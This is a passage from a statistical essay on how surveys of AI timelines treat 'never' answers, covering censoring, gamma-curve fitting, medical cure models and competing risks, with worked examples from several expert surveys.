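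An analyst who drops the three "never" answers gets a median of 30 years instead of 60. Treating them as censored at, say, 50 years is even worse. Only the person who said 60 remains after that point, so the curve jumps to 100% at 60 years, as if everyone who said "never" had answered 60 years. A placeholder of 100,000,000 years works much better, because it gives the same curve as infinity until that date, when the curve makes a meaningless jump to 100%.

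If the person who said 60 had said "never" instead, the curve would level off at 47% and there would be no median. Medical researchers report this as "median not reached". Survey analysts could do the same when too few respondents give a date, which would be clearer than publishing a median of 100,000,000 years.

At AI@50, the median vote was "more than 50 years". Because the form listed "never" as a separate option, the curve must eventually rise to 59%, the share who chose any dated option, so the median falls somewhere beyond 50 years. If the form had combined "never" with "more than 50 years", nobody could tell whether the median voter meant a later date or "never".

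Fixed-years answers can be censored too. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent given that format put the chance of FAOL within 50 years at 10%. For at least half of the group, the probability would therefore reach 50% more than 50 years away, if ever. This is consistent with the median of 70 years among respondents given the fixed-probabilities format.

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that censoring is unrelated to the date a person would have given. This is reasonable if surveyors randomly assign forms with different last options, but doubtful if an analyst pools several surveys whose last options differ, because the people who answered them probably differed too.

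### Why the expected date is infinite

"Never" causes a similar problem within one person's forecast. A person's expected date is the average of all the dates they consider possible, weighted by probability. Surveys usually publish a different kind of mean. Müller and Bostrom's mean 50% year of 2081, for example, averages the dates at which different respondents' forecasts reach 50%. That mean can be finite even if every respondent thinks the milestone might never arrive.

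In terms of the cumulative distribution F(t), the expected wait is

E[T] = ∫₀^∞ (1 − F(t)) dt.

The expected wait for a milestone is the sum, over all future years, of the probability that it has still not arrived. If a respondent gives "never" a probability of π, each year adds at least π to that sum. The first H years therefore add at least πH, which grows without limit as H increases. Any π above zero, even one in a million, makes the expected date infinite.

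The imaginary researcher from the first section has a 50% year 30 years away and a never probability of 30%. With straight-line interpolation between the researcher's answers, the expected wait depends entirely on where the analyst stops counting:

| Stop counting after | Expected wait up to that point |
|---|---|
| 75 years | 40 years |
| 100 years | 47 years |
| 1,000 years | 317 years |
| 1,000,000 years | About 300,000 years |

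Medical statisticians sometimes report a figure like those in the right-hand column, called a restricted mean, along with its cut-off. It is a legitimate summary as long as the cut-off is stated. With a cut-off of 75 years, the figure is the "expected wait within the next 75 years", which is different from an expected date.

Even when many people's probabilities are averaged, the expected date is infinite if any one of them gives "never" some chance. If one respondent in a thousand gives "never" a 10% chance and everyone else gives it none, the group's probability of "never" is 0.01%, and its expected date is infinite. Very different forecasts can also have the same expected date. It is infinite both for someone who is 99.9% sure that the milestone will arrive next year and gives "never" a 0.1% chance, and for someone who is 99.9% sure that it will never arrive.

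## Fitting a gamma curve to each respondent

The Expert Surveys on Progress in AI average respondents' distributions rather than their dates, so a placeholder for "never" can affect the headline year only through the curve fitted to the respondent who wrote it. How much of that respondent's doubt the curve retains depends on the shapes it can take.

### Why fit a curve at all?

Respondents typed three numbers into text boxes and never saw a curve. Adamczewski thinks reporting the raw answers may be better for a single question in a single format, because a curve adds assumptions that nobody stated.

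That no longer works when an analyst combines the two formats, because half the sample answered in years and the other half in probabilities.

Curves also give probabilities for dates that weren't in the questionnaire. Comparing the 2016 and 2023 surveys at one calendar date requires a curve, because the next 10 years end in 2026 for someone who answered in 2016 and in 2033 for someone who answered in 2023. Dates also differ within a single survey, since the fixed-years question on HLMI uses 40 years where the others use 50. This was a mistake in the 2016 questionnaire that later surveys kept for consistency.

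Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, give another reason for fitting a curve. They surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019 and hoped to score the forecasts eventually. Suppose a respondent gives a high probability that an event will happen by July 7, and it happens on July 14. The forecast looks bad if it is judged only on July 7. A curve gives a probability for every date, so the forecast can get credit for being only a week off.

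### The gamma distribution

Grace and colleagues used gamma distributions for the 2016 survey, and the later surveys in the series kept them. The density, which shows how a person's probability is spread over the years t from now, is

f(t) = t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θ^k), for t > 0.

The analyst can adjust two numbers, the shape k and the scale θ (in years). The gamma function Γ(k), an extension of the factorial, makes the total probability equal 100%. The cumulative distribution F(t) is the area under the density up to t.

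When k is a whole number, the curve describes the wait for k breakthroughs that happen one after another, where each takes θ years on average and has the same chance of coming each year until it does. The mean wait is kθ. The shape k can be any positive number. When k is 1, the chance that the milestone arrives in the coming year, given that it hasn't arrived yet, is always the same. That chance starts low and rises if k is larger than 1, and starts high and falls if k is smaller.

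For each respondent, a computer looks for the k and θ that minimize

[F(t₁) − p₁]² + [F(t₂) − p₂]² + [F(t₃) − p₃]²,

where the t's and p's are the person's three pairs of dates and probabilities. This is a least-squares fit, and it works the same way for both question formats.

The formula measures errors in probability, even when the respondent's answers were years. If someone's 90% year is a placeholder of 100,000,000 years and the curve has already reached 100% by then, the error is 10 percentage points. The *espai* code that Adamczewski posted under the username tadamcz can also use squared error in years, which would make the placeholder far outweigh the other two answers.

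A gamma curve often fits ordinary answers well. In 2023, the median answers about HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years for chances of 10%, 50% and 90%. If one person had given all three, a gamma curve with a shape of 1.52 and a scale of 16.6 years would give 10%, 50% and 89% at those times. The FAOL medians of 40, 70 and 100 years fit less well, because a curve that passes through the first two points gives only 83% at 100 years.

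A gamma curve can't assign any probability to "never", because F(t) approaches 100% for every shape and scale. If the milestone hasn't yet arrived, its yearly chance of arriving settles near 1/θ in the long run, so a curve with a scale of 50 years eventually gives about 2% a year. For a respondent who thinks the milestone may never arrive, that yearly chance has to shrink towards zero.

The next three examples are illustrative calculations, not published fits. They cover the main ways a doubtful respondent's answers can reach the program.

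### "Never" at the 90% level

The imaginary researcher from the first section gives the milestone a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 30, and answers "never" for 90%. With 100,000,000 years as the placeholder for "never", the best-fitting gamma curve has a shape of 2.14 and a scale of 16.5 years. It passes through the first two points, and the third has no effect on the fit.

| Years from now | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 75 | 100 | Eventually |
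|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's own view | 10% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Fitted gamma curve | 10% | 30% | 50% | 78% | 93% | 98% | 100% |

The researcher said the chance would never reach 90%, but the fitted curve reaches 90% after about 68 years, which is within a young person's lifetime, and 99% after about 114.

The program returns a curve that misses the third point because fitting that point would make the sum of squared errors larger. The miss is 10 percentage points, which adds 0.01 to the sum. To stay below 100% for 100,000,000 years, the curve would need a scale of many millions of years, and it would then be almost flat between year 10 and year 30. The closest such a curve could get is about 30% at both dates, which is 20 points off each time and adds about 0.08.

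Placeholders of 1,000 years and 100,000,000 years give the same result, because the fitted curve is indistinguishable from 100% long before year 1,000. About four people seem to have written "never" for HLMI in 2023, all of them only at the 90% level, and their answers were probably fitted this way.

### "Never" at more than one level

A respondent might give a 10% chance within 50 years and answer "never" for both 50% and 90%. The program then has to fit both 50% and 90% at the same placeholder date. The best compromise is 70%, halfway between them, and a gamma curve can pass through both that point and 10% at 50 years. With a placeholder of 100,000,000 years, the curve's shape parameter is about 0.13 and its scale is about 2.2 billion years.

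| Placeholder for "never" | Chance within 1 year | Within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 2% | 10% | 13% | 31% |
| 1,000,000 years | 5% | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| 100,000,000 years | 6% | 10% | 11% | 15% |

This curve preserves most of the person's doubt for any date a reader might care about. Changing the placeholder from a million years to a hundred million barely affects the probability at 100 years, which fits Grace and colleagues' statement that the placeholder's value didn't matter to their 2023 results.

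The first column shows a strange side effect of the fit. A gamma curve can only be this flat over the centuries if it rises steeply at the start, so when a person gives the milestone a 10% chance in 50 years, their fitted curve gives it a 6% chance in the first year. A larger placeholder makes this worse.

A program also might not find this curve. Fitting programs usually start from a guess and improve it in small steps. If the guess is an ordinary curve, with a scale of decades, F(100,000,000) is 100%, and small changes to k and θ leave it there. The two "never" answers then don't help the program improve its guess, so it could settle on any ordinary curve that gives 10% at 50 years. One with a shape of 1 gives 19% at 100 years and reaches 50% after 329 years. That result wouldn't depend on the placeholder either, but it is quite different from the one in the table. A fit can therefore be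 insensitive to the placeholder without handling "never" well.

The answers constrain the curve even less when someone says "never" at all three levels. Any best-fitting curve then gives 50% at the placeholder date, and infinitely many gamma curves do this with the same sum of squares. One with a shape of 1 gives practically no chance within 100 years, while one with a shape of 0.1 gives 13%.

### Zero at every date

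In the fixed-years format, the firmest doubters answer 0% at 10, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve is always slightly above zero, but it can get as close as anyone likes if it is late enough. There is no best fit, because a later curve always does a tiny bit better. All three of these curves match the answers to within a third of a percentage point:

| Shape | 50% year | Chance within 50 years | Chance within 100 years |
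|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 years away | 0.3% | 50% |
| 10 | 200 years away | 0.02% | 3% |
| 1 | 1,000,000 years away | 0.003% | 0.007% |

A fitting program stops when further improvements become too small to matter, so the curve it returns depends on where it started and on the threshold for stopping. The data-cleaning rules that Grace and colleagues give for the 2023 survey cover answers that contain words, decreasing probabilities or calendar years, but not rows of zeros. Adamczewski looked at the fitted FAOL curves and found a large cluster of respondents still near 0% in 2100. That suggests the program gave many doubters very late curves, though he doesn't say how many of them had answered 0% throughout.

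In 2023, about 7% of everyone who answered the FAOL question were fixed-years respondents who gave FAOL a 0% chance even at 50 years. These answers are much more common than written answers of "never". Replacing the latest curve in the table with the earliest for all of these respondents would raise the group's probability at 100 years by nearly 4 percentage points.

Answers slightly above zero are hard to fit too. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports median FAOL probabilities of 0% at 10 years, 0.01% at 20 and 3% at 50. If these were one person's answers, a gamma curve with a shape of 8 and a scale of 14 years would match them almost perfectly and reach 50% after 107 years. A curve with a shape of 3 and a scale of 75 years would also give 3% at 50 years and miss the 20-year answer by only a quarter of a percentage point, but it would reach 50% after 201 years.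 The two sums of squared errors differ by about six millionths, so the choice between the curves depends on whether the person meant 0.01% or 0.26% at 20 years, a distinction few people could defend.

### Other curves and other measures of error

Adamczewski tested whether the choice of curve affected the 2023 results. His first objection to the gamma was that it has two adjustable numbers, while each respondent gave three points. It can match any two of the points exactly, but usually not the third, so fitting it changes even the answers people actually gave. He notes that the earlier analyses never justified choosing the gamma, and he knows of no strong argument for imposing any particular family of curves.

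He also found that when a gamma curve can't match all three answers, least squares tends to match two closely and miss the third. In the worst fits, the missed point was always the 10% or the 90% one, never the 50% one. In one of his examples, a respondent gave the milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%.

Under squared error, this counts as a miss of 10 points, no worse than a fit of 60% to an answer of 50%. The miss is far larger in terms of odds, because the respondent gave 9 to 1 odds that the milestone would happen by then and the fitted odds are 777 times higher. The same change from even odds would turn 50% into more than 99.8%.

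Adamczewski therefore prefers the log loss, which for each point is

−[p log F(t) + (1 − p) log(1 − F(t))].

The log loss is smallest when F(t) equals the stated probability p, and it grows without limit as F(t) approaches 100% for an event the respondent considered uncertain. It avoided the extreme misses in his comparison. He judged that squared error fit more than 15% of the data extremely poorly, although most of its fits were close to those from the log loss.

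However, the log loss works poorly with a placeholder date. Take the imaginary researcher again, with 10% at 10 years, 50% at 30 years and 90% at 100,000,000 years. The squared-error curve is practically 100% at the last date, which makes its log loss very large. The gamma curve with the lowest log loss avoids this but fits the other two answers poorly, giving about 29% at 10 years, 31% at 30 years and 34% at 100 years. The squared-error curve omits the researcher's doubt about whether the milestone will ever arrive. The log-loss curve reflects that doubt but not the expectation that the milestone will probably arrive fairly soon, so neither curve is a fair summary of the three answers.

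For the all-zero respondent, the log loss also keeps improving as the curve moves later, so there is still no best fit.

Adamczewski also used both measures of error to fit the Weibull distribution, which has two adjustable numbers, and the generalized gamma, which has three. In his experiments, the third number didn't seem to be enough to match every set of three points, but he has no proof of this. He then used what he calls flexible distributions, smooth interpolated curves that always pass through all three points. He developed these himself over several years, and their mathematical details are proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so that others can check the results.

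Switching from squared error to the log loss hardly changed the group curve, and switching from gamma curves to flexible ones changed it only slightly more. Adamczewski is highly confident that the flexible curves are an improvement, but he describes their numerical impact as minimal.

Rewriting the code may have affected the results about as much as changing the curve. With the original choices, his new program gives 2047 as the group's 50% year for HLMI, matching the published result, but 2110 for FAOL instead of 2116. He doesn't explain the six-year gap. It could come from fits with no clear best answer, like the ones above, or from small differences in how the two programs handle the data.

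### The 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues also fitted gamma curves by least squares, using *optim*, a general-purpose search function in the programming language R. They then took the median of everyone's shapes and, separately, the median of everyone's scales, and drew one curve from the two medians instead of averaging the curves. They chose this method partly because earlier research had found that it gave more accurate forecasts, and partly because outliers affect it less, so a handful of respondents with scales of a billion years would hardly change the result.

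A weakness of taking the median shape and the median scale separately is that they can come from different people. If three respondents have shapes of 1, 2 and 4 and scales of 50, 60 and 10 years, their curves reach 50% after 35, 101 and 37 years. The median shape is 2 and the median scale is 50 years, so the group curve reaches 50% after 84 years, even though two of the three individual curves reach it in less than half that time.

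The median-parameters curve gave 2060 as the group's 50% year for human-level machine intelligence, and Zhang and colleagues got a very similar year when they averaged the probabilities. The two curves differed more in the tails. The median-parameters curve was steeper than both the averaged curve and a line smoothed through the raw answers without assuming a particular shape.

Zhang and colleagues write that a gamma curve assumes the probabilities eventually reach 100%, which respondents may not believe, and that this is probably part of the reason for the steepness. They advise readers to keep this limitation in mind when looking at dates far in the future. The assumption can't fully explain the steepness, because the averaged curve was also made from gamma curves and was less steep. Taking medians probably accounts for much of the difference.

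Few people seem to have written "never" in this survey either. Zhang and colleagues removed only two responses for containing unintelligible text instead of a number, so at most two people can have lost their answers that way for writing "never". The researchers don't mention a placeholder rule.

### Why bad fits matter so little, and whether that covers "never"

Adamczewski found it somewhat surprising that poor individual fits had so little effect on the group. He suggests that most of the fits were good enough. When he plotted the errors, several of the distributions looked biased, but usually about 80% of the errors were close to zero. He says he still doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

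Poor fits have a limited effect on the group's 50% year, partly because a curve can overshoot a stated 90% by at most 10 points, however absurd the implied odds. If 15% of the curves overshot by the full 10 points at the same date, the group average would be 1.5 points too high. For HLMI, the group curve takes 16 years to rise from 20% to 50% and another 63 years to reach 80%, so an error of 1.5 points near the middle moves the 50% year by roughly one to three years. In practice, some curves are too high where others are too low, which reduces the error further. The curves also fit the 50% answers best, and those answers have the most influence on the year people quote.

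The "never" answers in the 2023 data have little effect on the average for a similar reason. They came from four people, about 0.2% of the 1,714 who answered the HLMI question. Even if each of their curves were 30 percentage points too high in 2100, the group's probability would be too high by less than 0.1 percentage points.

That is reassuring about the 2023 survey, but it wouldn't apply to a survey in which many people say "never". In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 16.5% of respondents said "never" at the 90% level. If all of them had the same views as the imaginary researcher, gamma curves would make the group's probability at 100 years 4.6 points too high. These errors can't cancel out, because a curve that must reach 100% will eventually be too high for anyone who thinks the event may never happen.

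Gamma curves also erase doubts that respondents had no chance to express. In the fixed-years format, the imaginary researcher would answer 10%, 35% and 65% at 10, 20 and 50 years, with no "never" for an analyst to recode. The best gamma curve gives 15%, 31% and 66% at those dates, which is a tolerable fit. But it gives 91% at 100 years, where the researcher's own figure is 70%, and checking the fit against the three answers would not reveal this error.

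Adamczewski's tests can't detect this kind of error. The gamma, Weibull and generalized gamma curves all approach 100%, so their agreement doesn't show whether they should. His flexible curves are consistent with a written "never" up to the placeholder date, because they pass through 90% there. But if a respondent's last answer is 65% at 50 years, a flexible curve also has to assign the remaining 35% to later dates, because an ordinary probability distribution over dates must total 100%.

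This matters more for the FAOL year than for the HLMI year. The HLMI year of 2047 was 24 years away when people answered, well within the range of dates they were asked about, while the FAOL year of 2116 was 93 years away. The latest date in the fixed-years version was 50 years out, and the median answer there was 10%, so for most of those respondents the rest of the rise to 50% came from the fitted curve. The FAOL curve is also very flat by then. In Adamczewski's reconstruction it reaches 50% in 2110 but 80% only in 2843, so if the fitted curves overstate the group's probability by even a few points, the true 50% year could be decades later.

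## Giving "never" its own probability

A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent a respondent's doubt about whether a milestone will ever arrive. Adding one parameter, the probability π that the milestone never arrives, lets the curve level off at 1 − π instead.

### The leveling-off model

Write G(t) for a person's conditional forecast, the probability that the milestone has arrived by date t, assuming that it arrives at some point. G can be a gamma curve or any other curve that rises to 100%. The person gives the milestone a chance of 1 − π of ever arriving, so the full forecast is

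F(t) = (1 − π) G(t).

As t grows, G(t) approaches 100% and F(t) levels off at 1 − π. To find the person's 50% year, set F(t) to 0.5 and divide by 1 − π:

G(t) = 0.5 / (1 − π).

The 50% year is therefore the 0.5/(1 − π) quantile of the conditional forecast. The formula looks like the earlier one for shares of respondents who say "never", but here π is a probability in one person's forecast. For the imaginary researcher from the first section, π is 30%, so the 50% year is the 71st percentile of G. That is 30 years away. Assuming the milestone eventually arrives, the researcher's 50% year is 20 years away.

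The effect of π depends on which year an analyst wants. Suppose G covers half its remaining distance to 100% every 20 years, reaching 50% after 20 years and 75% after 40.

| Never probability π | 10% year | 50% year | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 years away | 20 years away | 66 years away |
| 5% | 3 | 22 | 85 |
| 10% | 3 | 23 | None |
| 20% | 4 | 28 | None |
| 30% | 4 | 36 | None |
| 40% | 5 | 52 | None |
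| 49% | 6 | 113 | None |
| 50% | 6 | None | None |

A small π barely changes the 50% year, but that year moves later quickly as π approaches 50%. If two people disagree only about whether π is 40% or 49%, their 50% years are about 60 years apart.

Under this model, a doubtful person should become more doubtful the longer the milestone takes to arrive. If it hasn't arrived by date t, the probability that it never will is π / (1 − F(t)). For the imaginary researcher, this probability starts at 30% and rises to 60% after 30 years without the milestone and 86% after 50. With a gamma curve, this probability would stay at zero however long the wait.

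### Cure models in medicine

Medical statisticians have used this model since the 1940s, because some patients recover from a disease and never die of it. *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a 1949 paper by J. W. Boag. Boag noticed that the survival times of patients who died of cancer fit a lognormal distribution quite well. He proposed that treatment permanently cures some proportion of patients, and that the lognormal distribution applies only to the rest.

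Boag tried this on 121 women with breast cancer. The Kaplan–Meier curve for his data levels off at about 30% survival (95% confidence interval 19% to 48%). In *Survival Curve for Cancer Patients Following Treatment* (1952), Berkson and Gage fitted a two-parameter curve to patients with breast and stomach cancer. Statisticians now usually credit the standard model to both papers.

In medical notation, the share of patients who have not had the event by time t is

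S(t) = π + (1 − π) S_u(t),

where S_u(t) is the same share among patients who are not cured. This is the survey model turned upside down, with S(t) = 1 − F(t) and S_u(t) = 1 − G(t). The main difference is in what π means. For Boag it was a share of patients, each of whom was either cured or not. In a timeline survey, there is only one milestone, and π is a person's degree of belief that it won't arrive.

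The model's best-known weakness is that it can't determine π from data that stop too early. Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow-Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, point out that statisticians can't distinguish a cured patient from an uncured one who leaves the study before having the event. So a study has to continue until practically every uncured patient has had the event.

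In *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) estimated a cured share of 32% among 261 leukemia patients, some of whom were followed for more than seven years. According to their fitted curve, only 0.2% of the uncured patients would still have been free of relapse, death or failed treatment at the end of follow-up. When they cut the same data off at one year, the curve was still falling, with no plateau.

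A plateau can also be false. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, simulated 5,000 patients whose risk rose and fell in regular waves. Every patient would eventually have had the event, so the true cured share was zero. A cure model estimated it at about 55% when observation ended during the first lull in risk, and about 25% when it ended during the second. Standard tests indicated both times that the follow-up was long enough.

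Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026) write in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* that short follow-up often makes the cured share look too high, because uncured patients who haven't yet had the event are mistaken for cured ones. Errors in other results are harder to predict. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a study by Othus and colleagues, who fitted cure models to six cancer trials at an earlier and a later date. The early estimates of mean survival were sometimes far off, in no consistent direction.

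### Three answers that fit two values of π

Fixed-years questions have the same weakness, because they stop at a set date. Suppose a respondent gives a milestone a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 40% within 50. The remaining 60% could belong to later dates, to "never", or to any mixture of the two.

A lognormal curve with a π of zero matches these answers to within half a percentage point. So does a Weibull curve, another common two-parameter shape, scaled down to level off at 50%.

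| Years from now | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent's answers | 10% | 20% | 40% | – | – | – |
| Lognormal curve, π = 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 58% | 74% | 100% |
| Weibull curve, π = 50% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 49% | 50% | 50% |

The first curve reaches 50% after 74 years, and the second never does. The three answers give an analyst no good reason to prefer either curve, so if a program estimates π from them, the result is a consequence of the curve it uses. The answers establish only that π is at most 60%.

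False plateaus are a realistic danger here too. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 survey covered in more detail at the end of this section, some respondents said that AGI will arrive either soon or not for a long time. Their forecasts rise, flatten and rise again, much like the curve for Putter and Andersen's simulated patients. If the last date on the form falls in the flat stretch, fitting a curve will misclassify the second rise as "never".

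### What "never" and a date reveal together

In a fixed-probabilities question, an answer of "never" sets a lower bound on π, as the first section showed, and a date sets an upper bound. Someone who gives a year for the 50% probability must think the milestone has at least a 50% chance of arriving, so π can't be above 50%.

In Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey, 2 of the 170 people ticked "never" at the 10% level, 7 at 50% and 28 at 90%. If everyone answered all three parts consistently, the 2 are among the 7, and the 7 are among the 28.

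| Answers | Possible values of π | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dates at all three levels | 0% to 10% | 142 |
| "Never" at 90% only | 10% to 50% | 21 |
| "Never" at 50% and 90% | 50% to 90% | 5 |
| "Never" at all three levels | 90% to 100% | 2 |

Giving everyone the lowest possible value makes the average never probability

(21 × 10% + 5 × 50% + 2 × 90%) / 170 = 3.8%.

Giving everyone the highest makes it

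(142 × 10% + 21 × 50% + 5 × 90% + 2 × 100%) / 170 = 18.4%.

So the average probability of "never" lies between about 4% and 18%. Nearly half of the upper figure comes from the 142 people who did not tick the box at all, since each of them could have given "never" a probability of up to 10% without any way to show it. If the survey had also asked for the year by which they saw a 99% chance, and all 142 had given one, the upper figure would fall to about 11%.

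The range is even less informative for the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. About four of the 875 people who received the fixed-probabilities question on HLMI seem to have written "never", and only at the 90% level. The same calculation gives an average probability of "never" between 0.05% and 10% for all 875.

The bounds also help to check fitted curves. The imaginary researcher's answers imply that the probability at 100 years is between 50% and 90%. The gamma curve in the previous section gave 98%, which no consistent reading of those answers allows.

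### Asking for the probability first

A survey respondent can state π, or something close to it, whereas a patient can't tell a statistician whether she is cured. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel for something close to π in a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The panel is a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records) and members of the public.

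In the first part of the question, respondents gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. In the second, they estimated when this will happen if it does. To count as AGI, an AI system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

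The median expert answered 80% to the first part. For the second, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the probabilities from the second part by 80% gives a rough unconditional forecast.

| Date | Probability if it happens before 2100 | Probability overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

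The overall 50% year is the 62.5th percentile (0.5/0.8) of the conditional forecast. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so it falls around 2057. The institute's article states the condition in its text, but its heading says only that experts have "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Someone who read only the heading would think the experts expected AGI about seven years earlier than they did.

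Superforecasters also gave a median of 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional year of 2047. The overall chance they give for 2047 or earlier is therefore about 40% as well.

These are approximations, because the product of two medians isn't always the median of the products. Suppose three experts give AGI a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, they give it a 50%, 80% and 20% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances for 2050 are 30%, 64% and 19%, with a median of 30%. The shortcut is exact if the experts who are most confident that AGI will arrive also expect it soonest. That is plausible, but the published medians aren't enough to confirm it.

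The other 20% includes "never", arrival in 2100 or later, and AGI that arrives without a majority of the panel agreeing that it has. For example, panelists might disagree about whether a system meets the definition, or a company might keep its best system secret.

How the 20% is divided affects the 90% year but not the 50% year, which comes before 2100. If "never" and "no agreement" together account for more than half of the 20%, there is no 90% year. If they account for less than half, the 90% year falls in the next century or later.

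### Separating "later" from "never"

Surveyors can separate the two by also asking whether the event will ever happen. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with expertise in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. They asked whether digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, are possible in principle, whether anyone will ever create one, and how likely that is to happen by each of several dates.

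The median answers were 90% for possible in principle, 73% for ever created and 65% for created by 2100. The means were 86.4%, 70.7% and 62.6%. Unlike medians, means can be subtracted from one another if nearly the same people answered each question.

| Outcome | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are impossible in principle | 13.6% |
| They are possible, but nobody ever creates one | 15.7% |
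| The first one appears after 2100 | 8.1% |
| The first one appears by 2100 | 62.6% |

If Caviola and Saad had asked only about dates up to 2100, the first three rows would have been combined into a single figure of 37.4%. Nearly four-fifths of that figure is "never", and only about half of the "never" share comes from doubt that digital minds are possible. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who consider digital minds likely or important, so the probabilities are less reliable than their relative sizes.

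The conditional and unconditional dates are about 17 years apart because respondents put so much probability on "never". If we draw straight lines between the average answers, the probability that a digital mind has been created reaches 50% in about 2054. If we also assume that one is eventually created, the probability reaches 50% in about 2037. Either year could appear in a headline as the date experts expect.

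### When something else happens first

Caviola and Saad's respondents most often mentioned a catastrophe as the obstacle to creating digital minds. Others mentioned regulation or a deliberate decision not to build them. In these cases "never" means that another event happened first and prevented their creation.

Medical statisticians call such events competing risks, and Putter and Andersen's main objection to cure models is that they can mishandle them. They reanalyzed 1,406 leukemia patients who had received bone marrow transplants. A cure model suggested that patients over 30 were slightly more likely to be cured of relapse, although the difference was not statistically significant. But 343 of the patients had died without relapsing, and the older ones were much more likely to do so. Putter and Andersen conclude that the older patients tended to die before they could relapse, rather than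 being cured. They recommend modeling both relapse and death without relapse over time, instead of estimating a single share of patients who never relapse.

The same approach works for a forecast. Suppose a milestone arrives at a constant rate of 3% a year, and something that would permanently prevent it, such as a catastrophe, arrives at 1% a year. The milestone comes first with probability 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, so π is 25%. The forecast has exactly the leveling-off form, with time t in years:

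F(t) = 0.75 × (1 − e^(−0.04t)).

A surveyor could get three different 50% years from a person who believes this, depending on the question.

| Question | 50% year |
|---|---|
| When will the milestone arrive? | 27 years away |
| When will it arrive, assuming nothing prevents it? | 23 years away |
| When will it arrive, if it ever does? | 17 years away |

The last figure is the earliest because a milestone that takes longer has more chances to be prevented. The cases in which it arrives are therefore mostly the quick ones.

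Müller and Bostrom asked a version of the second question, since they told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Their "never" answers should therefore exclude catastrophes, while Caviola and Saad's include them. This means the two surveys' "never" probabilities would not be comparable even if both had asked about the same milestone.

### A never probability that the curves left out

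Dreksler and colleagues asked everyone in their survey on subjective experience in AI for the probability that AI will never have it. They published the spread of the answers as well as the medians.

| | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Highest quarter at or above | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 AI researchers | 1% | 10% | 50% | 29% |
| 769 US adults | 3% | 25% | 70% | 37% |

The researchers' mean probability for "never" is almost three times their median because opinion is so spread out. Half of them gave "never" a chance of 10% or less, but at least a quarter gave it 50% or more. If a respondent puts "never" above 50%, there is no year by which their forecast reaches 50%. At exactly 50%, the forecast could just reach it. Yet the fixed-probabilities questions, which offered no "never" option, required everyone who received them to name a year for 50%.

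Dreksler and colleagues then fitted a curve to each person's three dated answers. They had planned to use gamma curves but found them too inflexible, so they tried four more flexible families in turn and kept the first curve that came within one year of every answer, or within one percentage point for one of the families. This worked for all but 109 people, about 9% of those they tried to fit. They left out anyone who gave an answer of 9999 or later. The form had no "never" option, so such an answer may well have been the closest available.

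The fitted points did not include the stated probability of "never", and ordinary versions of all four families rise to 100%, so the resulting curves contradict what people said about "never". If the researchers' average probability of "never" is 29%, their average chance of AI ever having subjective experience is 71%, and their average curve shouldn't go above that.

| | Ceiling from the "never" answers | Fitted average by 2100 | By 2150 | By 2200 |
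|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 71% | 71% | 79% | 83% |
| US adults | 63% | 71% | 77% | 80% |

The researchers' curve reaches its ceiling in about 2100. The public's curve rises above its ceiling in the early 2070s and is 17 points above it by 2200.

People who received fixed years gave average probabilities for 2100 of 61% among researchers and 58% among the public, both below the ceilings. These answers were consistent with their views on "never", and the excess appeared later, mostly because the curves kept rising after the last date in the question. For the half who received fixed probabilities, the fitted averages had already reached 77% among researchers and 78% among the public by 2100, so the problem began with their answers.

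A leveling-off curve would fix the first problem. The analyst would take π from each person's direct answer, divide the three stated probabilities by 1 − π, and fit G to the results. If someone gave 10%, 30% and 60% for the three dates and 25% for π, their G would pass through 13%, 40% and 80%.

The second problem is harder, because some of the answers contradict each other. A person who gave all of the public's median answers would say 2030, 2050 and 2075 for the three levels and 25% for "never". But a 90% chance by 2075 and a 25% chance of "never" add up to more than 100%. Perhaps this person read the date questions as asking when it will happen, assuming it does. In that case the dates describe G, and the overall 50% year is the 67th percentile of G, which is about 2060 instead of 2050.

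A rough test of that reading is to multiply the fixed-probabilities half's fitted averages for 2100 by the ceilings. If everyone in that half answered conditionally, the results should roughly match the other half's answers. The results are 55% for researchers and 49% for the public, compared with 61% and 58% in the other half. Without the multiplication, the figures are 77% and 78%, which are further off. Multiplying averages probably makes the results somewhat too low, since people with a small π are likely to expect later dates too. So many respondents may have been answering conditionally, but the averages can't show which ones.

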